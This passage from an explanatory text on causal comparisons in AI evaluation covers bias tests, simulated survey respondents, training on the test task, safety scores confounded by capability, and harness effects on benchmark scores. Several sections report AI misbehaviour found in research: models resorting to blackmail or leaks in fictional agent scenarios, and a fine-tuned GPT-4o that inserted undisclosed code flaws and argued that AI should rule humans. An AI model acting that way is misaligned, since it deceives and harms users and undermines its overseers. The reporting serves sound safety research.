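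Gender bias did survive the paraphrase baseline in a task about occupations. Two Qwen3 models read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. For each biography, Yang and colleagues took the log-odds of "professor" after a gender swap and subtracted the log-odds after a matched paraphrase. They then fitted

Δ*ᵢ* = β*dᵢ* + error

where *dᵢ* is 1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. For the larger model, β was about −0.49. If the model had thought a biography equally likely to describe a professor or a nurse, making the person female would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%.

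The gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase. For most biographies, the model was so confident that a shift of half a unit in the log-odds couldn't change its answer. A researcher who counted only flipped answers might have called the model practically unbiased.

### Is a paraphrase the right null?

A paraphrase is a suitable baseline for testing whether a model is *especially* sensitive to gender, but it is less suitable for deciding whether patients have a problem. If a gender swap changes 15% of diagnoses, many women receive a different diagnosis from men with the same symptoms, even if rewording the prompt would have changed as many. The paraphrase result shows that the model is unreliable for everybody, which is still a problem but calls for a different remedy.

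A paraphrase can also be too strict a baseline, because any rewording of a medical description may change its meaning. A doctor might take "fairly intense" to be slightly worse than "somewhat intense". Yang and colleagues point out that such changes in meaning inflate the baseline and make real effects harder to detect.

Matching the number of tokens doesn't match their importance either. An adverb near the end of a description may matter much less than the word that identifies the patient, whatever that word is. A closer null would change a word of the same kind in the same place. Young and Matthews did this with first names. For example, they replaced Keisha with Aaliyah, which changed the name but not the gender or race it suggested. Researchers can compare this swap with one that replaces Keisha with a typical name for a black man.

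### Equal flip rates can hide a bias

Flip rates don't record which way the answers changed. Suppose a model rates 1,000 patients as urgent or not urgent, with these results:

| Edit | Urgent to not urgent | Not urgent to urgent | Flip rate | Net change in urgent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 70 | 70 | 14% | 0 points |
| Male to female | 120 | 20 | 14% | −10 points |

A test that compared the flip rates would find no difference between the edits, although a tenth of the patients lose an urgent rating when they are described as women.

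Something similar happens in real models. Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs of descriptions from the records of a Boston emergency department, describing each patient once as a man and once as a woman, with a suitable first name. The models rated urgency on a five-level scale. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two versions differently in 12.0% of pairs, and Mistral-Small-3.2 did so in 12.7%. Mistral gave the woman the less urgent rating about as often as the man. DeepSeek gave it to the woman 2.15 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.90 to 2.44). The share of patients DeepSeek rated less urgent as women was about 4.4 percentage points higher than the share it rated less urgent as men.

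Young and Matthews then removed names, ages and genders, which should have made the two versions in each pair almost identical. DeepSeek's ratings still differed in 11.9% of pairs, but the ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00. Including the patient's gender strongly affected the direction of the flips but hardly changed their rate.

The original swap changed the name as well as the gender, so a second test changed only the gender words. DeepSeek's ratio in that test was 1.57. Gemini-3-Flash's was 1.00, compared with 1.34 when the name changed too, which suggests that Gemini's bias depends on the name. But the two Gemini tests ran through different hosting services, which may have affected the results.

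Direction also matters for another null result in *Compared to What?*. In 70 scenarios that asked for a yes-or-no decision about a person, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average in the larger Llama model. Neither this change nor any of 13 other demographic changes had an effect significantly different from that of a matched paraphrase. But the tests didn't account for direction. If paraphrases raise the log-odds about as often as they lower them, while changing race mostly raises them, then only changing race biases the answers, even if both kinds of change have equally large effects.

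A signed average can also hide effects that go in opposite directions. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) studies a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. The experiment kept each answer fixed and changed only the race or gender in the prompt. Answers scored higher with the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. These differences cancel out in an average over answers to both prompts, so researchers should also look at the signed effect separately for the answers to each prompt.

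### Facts that the model fills in

Even if wording made no difference, the model could still infer other facts from the edit. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) shows this with simulated shoppers. Gui and Toubia told GPT-4o-mini that it was a customer in a grocery shop and asked whether it would buy a product at a stated price. They tested 40 products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price, so a pack of Coca-Cola that normally cost $8.26 was priced as high as $16.52. They ran each combination 50 times and also put similar questions to about 1,000 Americans.

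The Americans bought less as the price rose. The simulated shoppers bought more at first and then less, and their demand curve kept this inverted-U shape even when the price of zero was left out.

To find out which unstated details varied with the price, Gui and Toubia left blanks in the prompt for the model to fill in. When the stated price was higher, the model filled in a higher price for the shopper's last purchase of the product, a higher price for a competing product, and a later expiry date. These things may well go together in ordinary sales data, since a shop with expensive cola probably charges more for other drinks too. But changing the shelf price in an experiment can't change what customers paid last month.

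This is a failure of information equivalence, as in the survey experiments about democracies. It goes further than with human respondents, who bring their own income and memories to the survey. A simulated shopper has only the characteristics that the prompt states or the model fills in. Let *x* stand for the unstated characteristics and *Y* for buying. A real experiment holds the mix of people fixed at every price:

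Σ*ₓ* E[*Y* | price, *x*] × P(*x*)

In a simulation, the mix can depend on the price:

Σ*ₓ* E[*Y* | price, *x*] × P(*x* | price)

Suppose 60% of thrifty shoppers buy a product at $6 and 20% at $12, while 90% of well-off shoppers buy it at $6 and 70% at $12. If shoppers are split evenly between the two types, doubling the price reduces the share who buy from 75% to 45%. But if the model simulates 80% thrifty shoppers at $6 and 80% well-off shoppers at $12, the share falls only from 66% to 60%.

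The evidence that such assumptions caused the inverted U is indirect. The filled-in blanks show what the model associates with a high price, but not how much these associations influenced its decisions to buy.

A conversation can also change which person a model simulates. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of two AI health coaches on a 30-year-old man simulated by a model. If one coach uses technical language about exercise, the model may start to play a serious athlete, while with the other coach it plays someone less active. If the man then reports more satisfaction with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may be playing someone easier to please.

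Simulated people don't have to be realistic in every way for a comparison to work. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses Perkowski's argument that a simulation's errors about an individual cancel out when researchers compare the same simulated person in both arms. The errors cancel only if the model doesn't systematically favour one arm, and the inverted U suggests that it sometimes does.

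### Why more detail helps only partly

Stating the background facts in the prompt, as Dafoe and colleagues did in the detailed version of their survey, only partly solves the problem. When Gui and Toubia gave the simulated shoppers details such as age, income and occupation, the results improved but were still unrealistic. They then also fixed the price of a competing drink at $8.26 in the prompt. The simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more. Real shoppers don't all check the rival brand's price, but mentioning it in the prompt made it decisive. Psychologists use the term focalism for this excessive attention to whatever a question mentions.

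In another test, Gui and Toubia added personal details step by step and compared the simulated purchases with those of real people. With 14 demographic details, the average error in the probability of buying was 22.5 percentage points. Adding a score for how easily the person spends money reduced it to 9.7, but adding further details, such as financial literacy and personality, raised it again, to 19.3 with all 30. Gui and Toubia suspect focalism, the tendency to give too much weight to the information in focus, but they tried only one order, and another might have given a different pattern. A researcher with no human data for comparison wouldn't know when to stop adding details.

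Lin and colleagues suggest choosing details directly relevant to the treatment and the outcome. In their experiments, such details substantially reduced the drift between arms, while less relevant ones had inconsistent effects and sometimes increased it. To choose a value for a detail, such as how often a user exercises, they ask simulated users in both arms, pick one answer at random, and write it into the prompts for both arms.

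### Telling the model about the experiment

Gui and Toubia prefer to remove the ambiguity that lets the price convey other information. "The product is priced at $12. Would you buy it?" could be a question about what shoppers would do if an experimenter set the price at $12, or about what shoppers do in places where the price happens to be $12. The correct answers differ, so no model can be right about both if it receives the same prompt for each.

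Their solution is to describe the experimental design in the prompt. They tell the model that the customer is answering a survey, that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the random draw. The model then has no reason to assume from a high price that the shop is expensive. The error fell in every GPT model they tested, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-4.1, with reductions ranging from 1% to more than 60%.

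For GPT-4o-mini, the error fell from 53 percentage points to 40, still very large. Training the model on real survey answers helped much more. Its error on kinds of product left out of the training data was 13.4 points when the prompts hid the design in both training and testing, and 11.3 when they revealed it in both. Revealing the design mattered more when the training data also included irrelevant Amazon purchase records, reducing the error from 23.3 points to 12.0.

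The prompts also differ in the role they assign the model, which is a customer in the original prompt and an expert in predicting customers' behaviour in the new one. This difference may account for some of the improvement. Testing each role with and without the description of the design would show how much.

Revealing the design might also lead the model to give the expected answer. Experimenters usually hide the design from human participants because people may try to give researchers the results they seem to want. If the prompt states that prices were random, the model may identify the task as a demand experiment and produce the falling curve found in economics textbooks. Gui and Toubia's prompt doesn't state a hypothesis, but the hypothesis is easy to guess. The smaller errors don't rule out this explanation, because a textbook curve would also be closer to the human answers than an inverted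 U. A better test would use experiments with surprising results, especially ones published after the model's training. If revealing the design still moved the predictions towards the actual results, the model would be doing more than repeating what people expect.

How the model reaches a correct answer may not matter to someone who only wants to predict sales. But a hospital testing a model for bias can't use this remedy, because telling the model that the patient's sex is under test could change the behaviour the hospital wants to measure. A later section discusses this problem.

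### A procedure for comparing two prompts

The hospital should start with several wordings of the same change, such as "a 60-year-old woman", "Sex: F" and "she", each with a male counterpart. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of names, numbers or fictional cities, using 50 nearly identical versions of the question. Even small changes in the question affected which items the models preferred. They compared each pair 100 times, once in each order for every version of the question, but counted each pair as a single case in their significance tests. The hospital should likewise average each patient's results over the wordings before calculating a standard error across patients.

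The experiment also needs a matched null edit for each wording. This could be a paraphrase of the same length or, better, a replacement of the same kind of word that leaves the patient's sex unchanged. Half of the original descriptions should be of men and half of women, so that any general effect of editing doesn't look like an effect of sex.

The next step is to check which background facts the model infers. In separate runs, the hospital can ask about things that the edit should leave alone, such as the patient's income or how long the symptoms have lasted. For each fact, Lin and colleagues measure the total variation distance between the answers in the two arms:

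TVD = ½ Σ*_z* |P(*z* | arm 1) − P(*z* | arm 2)|

If the model describes 30% of the men and 50% of the women as having a low income, and the rest as not having one, the distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. Sampling error alone makes the distance positive, so the hospital should compare it with the distance between two batches run with the same prompt.

The main result should be a signed effect. For patient *i*, let

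*sᵢ* = average over wordings of [P(urgent | female) − P(urgent | male)]

If *sᵢ* has an average of −4 percentage points and a standard deviation of 20 points over 400 patients, the standard error is 20/√400 = 1 point, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to −2. The hospital should report the average shift in percentage points. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that a common standardised measure divides the average shift by the spread of shifts across individuals, so a tiny shift can look enormous if it is the same for everyone.

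Suppose the check shows that the model also assumes the women's symptoms began more recently. The hospital can add the true duration to both versions and run the comparison again. If the effect disappears, the model was probably relying on that assumption. But if the descriptions in daily use don't mention duration, the original difference of −4 points is still the better estimate of how the model will treat women there.

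## Comparing AI models that were trained differently

The hospital in the previous section ran both versions of its prompt through the same model. If it compares two different models instead, almost everything about their training may differ, including the training text, the model size, the computing power used, and the post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. The models may also come from different years and companies.

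Even two models from one company can have little in common. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested these two, both from Meta:

| | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | April 2024 |
| Size | 70 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Amount of training text | 2 trillion tokens | 15 trillion tokens |
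| Choice of training text | Mostly web pages | A mixture that Meta chose with the help of benchmark tests |
| Training compute | 8.4 × 10²³ operations | 7.2 × 10²³ operations |
| Post-training | None | None |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The compute figures are estimates, calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The two models perform about equally well, but the scores don't show whether this is because more text makes up for a smaller model, because Meta's choice of text suited the tests, or both.

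As in the refusal example, more test questions wouldn't separate the causes. If one model answers 70% of 10,000 questions correctly and another answers 65%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 3.7 to 6.3 points. With 100,000 questions, it would narrow to 4.6 to 5.4 points, but a researcher asking whether better training text caused the gap would still have only one model trained on that text and one trained without it.

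Suppose that the scores of models trained on similar text have a standard deviation of 4 points because of everything else their developers do differently. The gap between two models' scores then has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points, even if the text has no effect and the test has a million questions. To isolate the effect of the text better, the researcher needs more models, with different combinations of training text and other developer choices.

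### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected 56 base models (models without post-training) dating from 2021 to mid-2024, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They tested all of them in the same way on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Both were among the most influential benchmarks of the time.

They wanted to know whether newer models score higher than older ones for the same amount of compute. They fitted this equation to the scores:

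A = α × max(0, log C − *c*) + θN + r + error

A is a model's accuracy and C is its training compute. r is the score from guessing, and c is the point on the compute scale where models begin to do better than that. Above c, accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute at the rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with equal compute. Models from one family share data and methods, so the standard errors are clustered by family.

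The newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K. Developers seem to have learned to get much better results from the same computing power.

But developers had also begun to prepare their models for this kind of test. From late 2023, technical reports mention adding instructions and answers to the main training data, rewriting documents as questions, or choosing the mixture of text that gave the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call all of this training on the test task, and they don't regard it as cheating. It differs from contamination, in which the test questions get into the training data, just as practising multiple-choice questions differs from seeing the exam in advance.

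Nobody outside the companies knows how much of this preparation each model received, so it can't be added to the equation as another variable. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead tried to make it equal by giving every model the same fine-tuning, a short period of further training on a particular kind of material, and then testing them all again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematical problems for GSM8K.

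The newer models' advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, and some had risen more than ten points from chance level. We would expect this if the newer models had already had most of the practice.

### Recreating the gap in older models

The first result shows that giving all the models the same fine-tuning removes the gap, but not that practice at the task can produce a gap that large. To test whether it can, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used only the older models. They copied each of the larger ones and fine-tuned the copies on the task data. Each copy had the same size, original training text, date and developer as its original, so the two differed only in practice at the task.

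The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. The difference is plausible, since every copy had been trained for these tests, while some newer models may not have been. Further fine-tuning of both groups then reduced the gaps to about 0.6 points. So the remedy can remove an advantage whose cause the researchers knew, because they had created it.

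They also trained a classifier to guess whether a model was old or new from its compute and score. It was right 65% of the time with MMLU scores and 74% with GSM8K scores. After the old models were fine-tuned, its accuracy fell to 52% and 53%, hardly better than chance.

Changing the test format gives independent evidence. On the ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks, the tester normally checks which of four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In this format, newer and older models with equal compute differed by about a point or less. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to the other format cut the gap from 6.8 points to less than one. If the newer models' lead came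 from memorised questions or greater knowledge, much of it should have remained in both formats.

The division by date was also only one of several that would have produced an apparent success story. This table gives the gaps at equal compute, in percentage points, with the size of the gap after common fine-tuning in the last column of each test:

| Comparison | MMLU, before | MMLU, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
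|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older base models | 7.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without task practice | 8.6 | 0.6 | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Models trained on English and Chinese, and mainly on English | 9.2 | 0.9 | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Newer and older chat models | 6.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 | 2.7 |

Someone who saw only the "before" figures in the third row might have concluded that learning Chinese raises a model's mathematics score by 12 points.

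The same side factor affects comparisons between small and large models. On MMLU, the older models did no better than guessing until their training compute reached about 10²² operations, and then improved quickly, a pattern researchers call emergence. After practice on 64,000 questions, the improvement began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Many of the smaller models had evidently lacked skill at answering multiple-choice questions, so their scores had understated their knowledge.

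### What the causal reading assumes

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that practice at the test task is the main reason why newer models scored higher. They set out the assumptions behind this in an appendix. Let T be the amount of practice a model has had. Accuracy depends on compute, practice and date:

A = f(C) + ψN + γT + error

Fine-tuning is supposed to set T to the same value for every model, so any gap that remains between newer and older models should be ψ, the effect of date that doesn't come from practice. The estimate of ψ is −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9, 95% confidence interval about −2.2 to 1.4) and 0.0 points on GSM8K (standard error 3.2, 95% confidence interval about −6.3 to 6.3). This is good evidence that little else changed for MMLU, but newer models could still have a real advantage of six points on GSM8K, a third of the original gap.

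Making T equal requires saturation, meaning that a model that has already practised a lot gains almost nothing from more practice. Otherwise the newer models would stay ahead, because they would have their old practice plus the new. The older models caught up, which fits saturation. But the argument is partly circular, because the same result is also the evidence that nothing else separates the two groups.

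Results on harder tests are less clear. Fine-tuning reduced the newer models' advantage only from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU Pro, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on a set of difficult mathematics problems, and both remaining gaps are statistically significant. MMLU Pro has ten options per question, while the practice questions mostly had four. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cut each MMLU Pro question to four options, fine-tuning reduced the gap from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining gap was not significant. So the practice questions probably didn't match the test's format well enough, though the newer models may also be a little better at hard questions.

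Fine-tuning could also make the groups equal by damaging the newer models. The usual settings lowered the accuracy of several models, all from after November 2023, so the researchers used gentler settings for those. They then repeated the MMLU comparison using the most favourable of five settings for each newer model and the original settings for the older models. The estimated gap moved only from −0.5 to 0.5 points.

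The equation also assumes that practice during the main training has the same effect as practice afterwards, and that practice helps newer and older models equally. The second assumption rules out an interaction like the one between the safety training and the new prompt in the refusal example. If newer training text made practice more effective, no single number would describe the contribution of either the text or the practice.

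Finally, holding training compute fixed is a choice about what to estimate. Newer models are often trained with far more compute, and the comparison excludes whatever they gain from it. It also excludes the benefits of being smaller. Llama 3 8B took about as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B, but it has roughly a ninth of the parameters, so it is much cheaper to run. Users could therefore see considerable progress even if there were none per unit of training compute.

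### Present performance and potential

An ordinary test measures how well a model performs as released, whereas a test after common fine-tuning measures how well it performs when given the same preparation as the other models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and in time it became normal. A coach choosing a runner for a race in Mexico City next week should take one already used to the altitude, but a coach with a year to prepare should ask who would be fastest after everyone had trained there.

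Like the clinic choosing between two hearing aids, a company that will use a model as it comes should compare the released versions, including their preparation. A company that plans to fine-tune the model on its own documents is more interested in potential, as is a researcher who wants to know whether a new way of choosing training text works better than an old one.

Potential would be of little use if it depended on which test followed the fine-tuning. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) examined whether it does, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model separately on each benchmark's training questions, producing 1,464 models, and ranked the results. They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they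 put in opposite orders.

The average τ between two benchmarks was 0.52 for the released models and 0.76 after all the models received the same fine-tuning. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better 76% of the time before this fine-tuning and 88% afterwards. Even benchmarks for the same skill had often disagreed before it. Within mathematics, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

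Fine-tuning seems to bring out differences that were already there, rather than create this agreement by making the models alike. Before any fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues ranked the base models by how well they predicted ordinary text from 2025. This ranking agreed well with the rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78). The evidence doesn't cover models with post-training, for which the agreement was only 0.51.

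Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks with anomalies, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve after fine-tuning, so their figures describe only tests on which the method works. Their models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. It isn't surprising that tests rank models of such different sizes similarly once all of them have been fine-tuned. A buyer choosing between models of the same size may find that the rankings differ more.

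The method can also be hard to apply, because some companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their models easily and many newer benchmarks have no training questions. It also works poorly when the outcome is a habit rather than a skill. If a researcher trained two assistants to refuse harmful requests before comparing how often they refuse, the training would remove the difference the researcher wanted to measure.

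### Capability as a side factor in safety scores

Differences in capability can confound comparisons of safety. When a company releases a larger model and reports that it is more truthful, its truthfulness score may have risen partly or entirely because the larger model knows more and reasons better.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general capability across 26 chat models. They combined each model's results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then compared the ranking by capability with the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

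| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Questions about people that the text answers | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Questions about people that the text leaves open | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventures | −0.50 |
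| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. By this standard, TruthfulQA measured capability as much as the capability tests did. Ren and colleagues call presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety "safetywashing".

They had expected arguments about what a benchmark means to be a poor guide, and the two versions of BBQ support that view. Even the choice of formula can change the result, since two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 0.96 and 0.20 with accuracy on the same test.

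We can roughly correct for differences in general capability. Suppose a company's new model scores 80% on a truthfulness test, its old model scores 70%, and the new model is 20 points better on general tests. If each extra point on general tests goes with 0.4 points of truthfulness among other models, we would expect capability alone to add 8 points, leaving 2 of the 10 points for the company's work on honesty. But the figure of 0.4 comes from models that also differ in other ways. Companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety, in which case the 0.4 would include some of the effect of safety work, and the correction would wrongly subtract it.

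Someone choosing a chatbot can use the uncorrected score, since repeating fewer misconceptions is an advantage whatever the reason. The correction matters when a company claims that a particular safety method caused the improvement, or when someone expects the improvement to carry over to situations where knowledge doesn't help.

Later studies confirm that capability matters, but not that its effect is always in the same direction. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how readily models choose dangerous behaviour. It reports only a weak correlation with the models' scores on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, and concludes that general capability and safe behaviour are largely separate. But votes are an imperfect measure of capability, and an imprecise measure makes any correlation look weaker. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.62 between their capability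 score and an earlier version of the LMArena ranking.

The largest study of this kind, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to scores on capability tests than to scores on other tests of the same kind. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to score worse.

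A model's score on the BBQ bias test can depend on its capability as well as its bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to choose who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

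Another bias test has the opposite problem. The model uses details such as a person's education, race and gender to predict whether they earn more than $50,000, and its score drops if the predictions differ between groups. A model that has learned more about existing inequality may therefore score worse.

Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method mattered for safety tests, as it had for ARC and HellaSwag. Two benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice or free answers marked by another model, tended to agree, and sharing a format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the influence of general ability before comparing subjects, so their results don't show how much the tests have in common apart from that.

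Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, made such an adjustment for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. They ranked up to 22 models by their results on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. More capable models completed more ordinary tasks (correlation 0.60) but were also more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios (the correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −0.44). Capability was almost unrelated to resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals (0.08). When Wang and colleagues added about 20 models, the correlation changed to −0.16 for safe behaviour in the fictional scenarios and 0.34 for resisting jailbreaks, though both changes could be due to chance. Because the correlations vary this much, there is evidently no standard amount to subtract from a safety score to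 account for capability.

They then asked whether different safety scores still agree among models of similar capability. For each safety score, they calculated how much higher or lower each model ranked than its capability predicted, then correlated these differences between scores. The strongest correlation (0.72, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97) was between jailbreak resistance and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Safety tests can therefore measure something beyond knowledge, but both of these tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result doesn't extend to safety in general.

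AgentHarm also shows how *low* capability can look like safety. It counts a harmful task as avoided if the agent tries it and fails. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models by this measure, with a score of 0.89, but it was also one of the three weakest on GPQA. Counting refusals separately would show how much of that score came from refusals and how much from failed attempts.

The study also shows that correlations across a small number of models can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that did well on AgentHarm tended to do badly at recognising harmless behaviour by other agents, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Although each model had answered hundreds of questions, a correlation across seven models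 has only seven data points.

### Matched training runs

All these corrections are meant to repair comparisons between models that other people made for other reasons. A researcher who can train models avoids most of these problems by starting both models from the same point and changing only the factor under study, as with the older models and their fine-tuned copies.

The design is even stronger with an active control, in which the baseline model gets an equal amount of extra training on material that lacks the target factor.

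Betley and colleagues (2025) used such baselines in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. The model then sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming, including arguments that AI should rule over humans.

Several things could have caused this. Perhaps any fine-tuning on code weakens a model's safety training, or perhaps flawed code is harmful to learn from whatever the circumstances. Betley and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the same starting model on two control datasets:

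| Training examples | Code | Does the user ask for flaws? | Hostile answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Flawed | No | Yes |
| Secure | Sound | No | Few or none |
| Educational | Flawed | Yes, for example for a security class | Few or none |

The model trained on the secure dataset gets the same kind of task and the same amount of training, so fine-tuning on code can't be the whole explanation. The educational dataset keeps the flawed code but changes the request. Its result shows that the flawed code isn't enough by itself and that the setting in which the assistant supplies it matters.

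The insecure and educational examples still differ in several ways. In the educational ones, the user consents to the flaws, the assistant deceives nobody, and the request contains extra words about a class. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of consent from that of honesty. It would help to have examples in which the assistant adds flaws the user didn't ask for but points them out, because these would remove the deception without changing the request.

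Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat with several datasets. Questions about pretraining are harder to test because each condition requires training a new model from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from the training data makes a model safer. It compared models of the same size and design, some trained from scratch on the full collection of text and others on a filtered version.

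The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered ones on the dangerous subjects and about as well on general tests. It was also much harder to add the missing knowledge to them by later fine-tuning, which matters for models that anyone can download and modify. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

Filtering still changes more than one thing. A filter that removes dangerous biology also removes some harmless biology, so the study estimates the effect of that filter, not of removing the dangerous facts alone. The filtered model must also train on either less text or replacement text. Researchers can check whether this change in the amount or mix of text matters by training another model with an equal amount of unrelated text removed.

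Chance affects the result even when two models' training is perfectly matched. Training starts from random numbers and takes the text in a random order, so two runs of an identical recipe give slightly different models. If two such runs differ by 1.5 points on a test, a gap of 2 points between a filtered and an unfiltered model is weak evidence that filtering had an effect, however many questions the test has. Researchers can measure this variation by repeating the baseline run, just as they can send the same prompt twice to see how much a model's answers vary. But repeating a run takes a lot of computing. The fine-tuning in the study of 56 models took about 10,000 hours on advanced processors, and training a large model from the beginning takes far more. Researchers therefore run most matched comparisons on small models or with short periods of fine-tuning, and have to argue separately that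 the result would hold for the largest models.

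## Comparing scores obtained under different test conditions

A single model can get very different scores on the same test, even with no difference in training at all. If two scores come from different test conditions, every condition that differs is a possible side factor. Anyone who wants to compare the scores can start with this list:

| Condition | What to check |
|---|---|
| Task set | Same questions and same version of the test |
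| Harness | Prompts, and how much the model can remember of its earlier steps |
| Tools | Code execution, web search, a place for notes |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and money, and how much each model used |
| Attempts | One try or the best of several, and how many runs the score averages |
| Hardware | Memory and processors, and what happens when a program exceeds its limit |
| Safeguards | Whether the filters of the public product were on |
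| Scorer | A person, a program or another model, and its errors in each arm |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, and how cheating, refusals and crashes count |

The harness is the software around a model in a test. It supplies the prompts and tools, handles the conversation history and enforces the limits.

Test makers can make it easier to check whether scores from different versions of a test are comparable. Terminal-Bench, which tests AI agents on computer tasks, now does this with its version numbers. A change in the first number means models must be retested, a change in the second means old answers must be regraded, and a change in the third leaves old scores valid.

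### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, published two headline scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, explains that the two scores come from different harnesses.

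The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward any notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

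The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% is from maximum effort and the 99.9% from high effort. The full results, with the cost of each run, allow a cleaner comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
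| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

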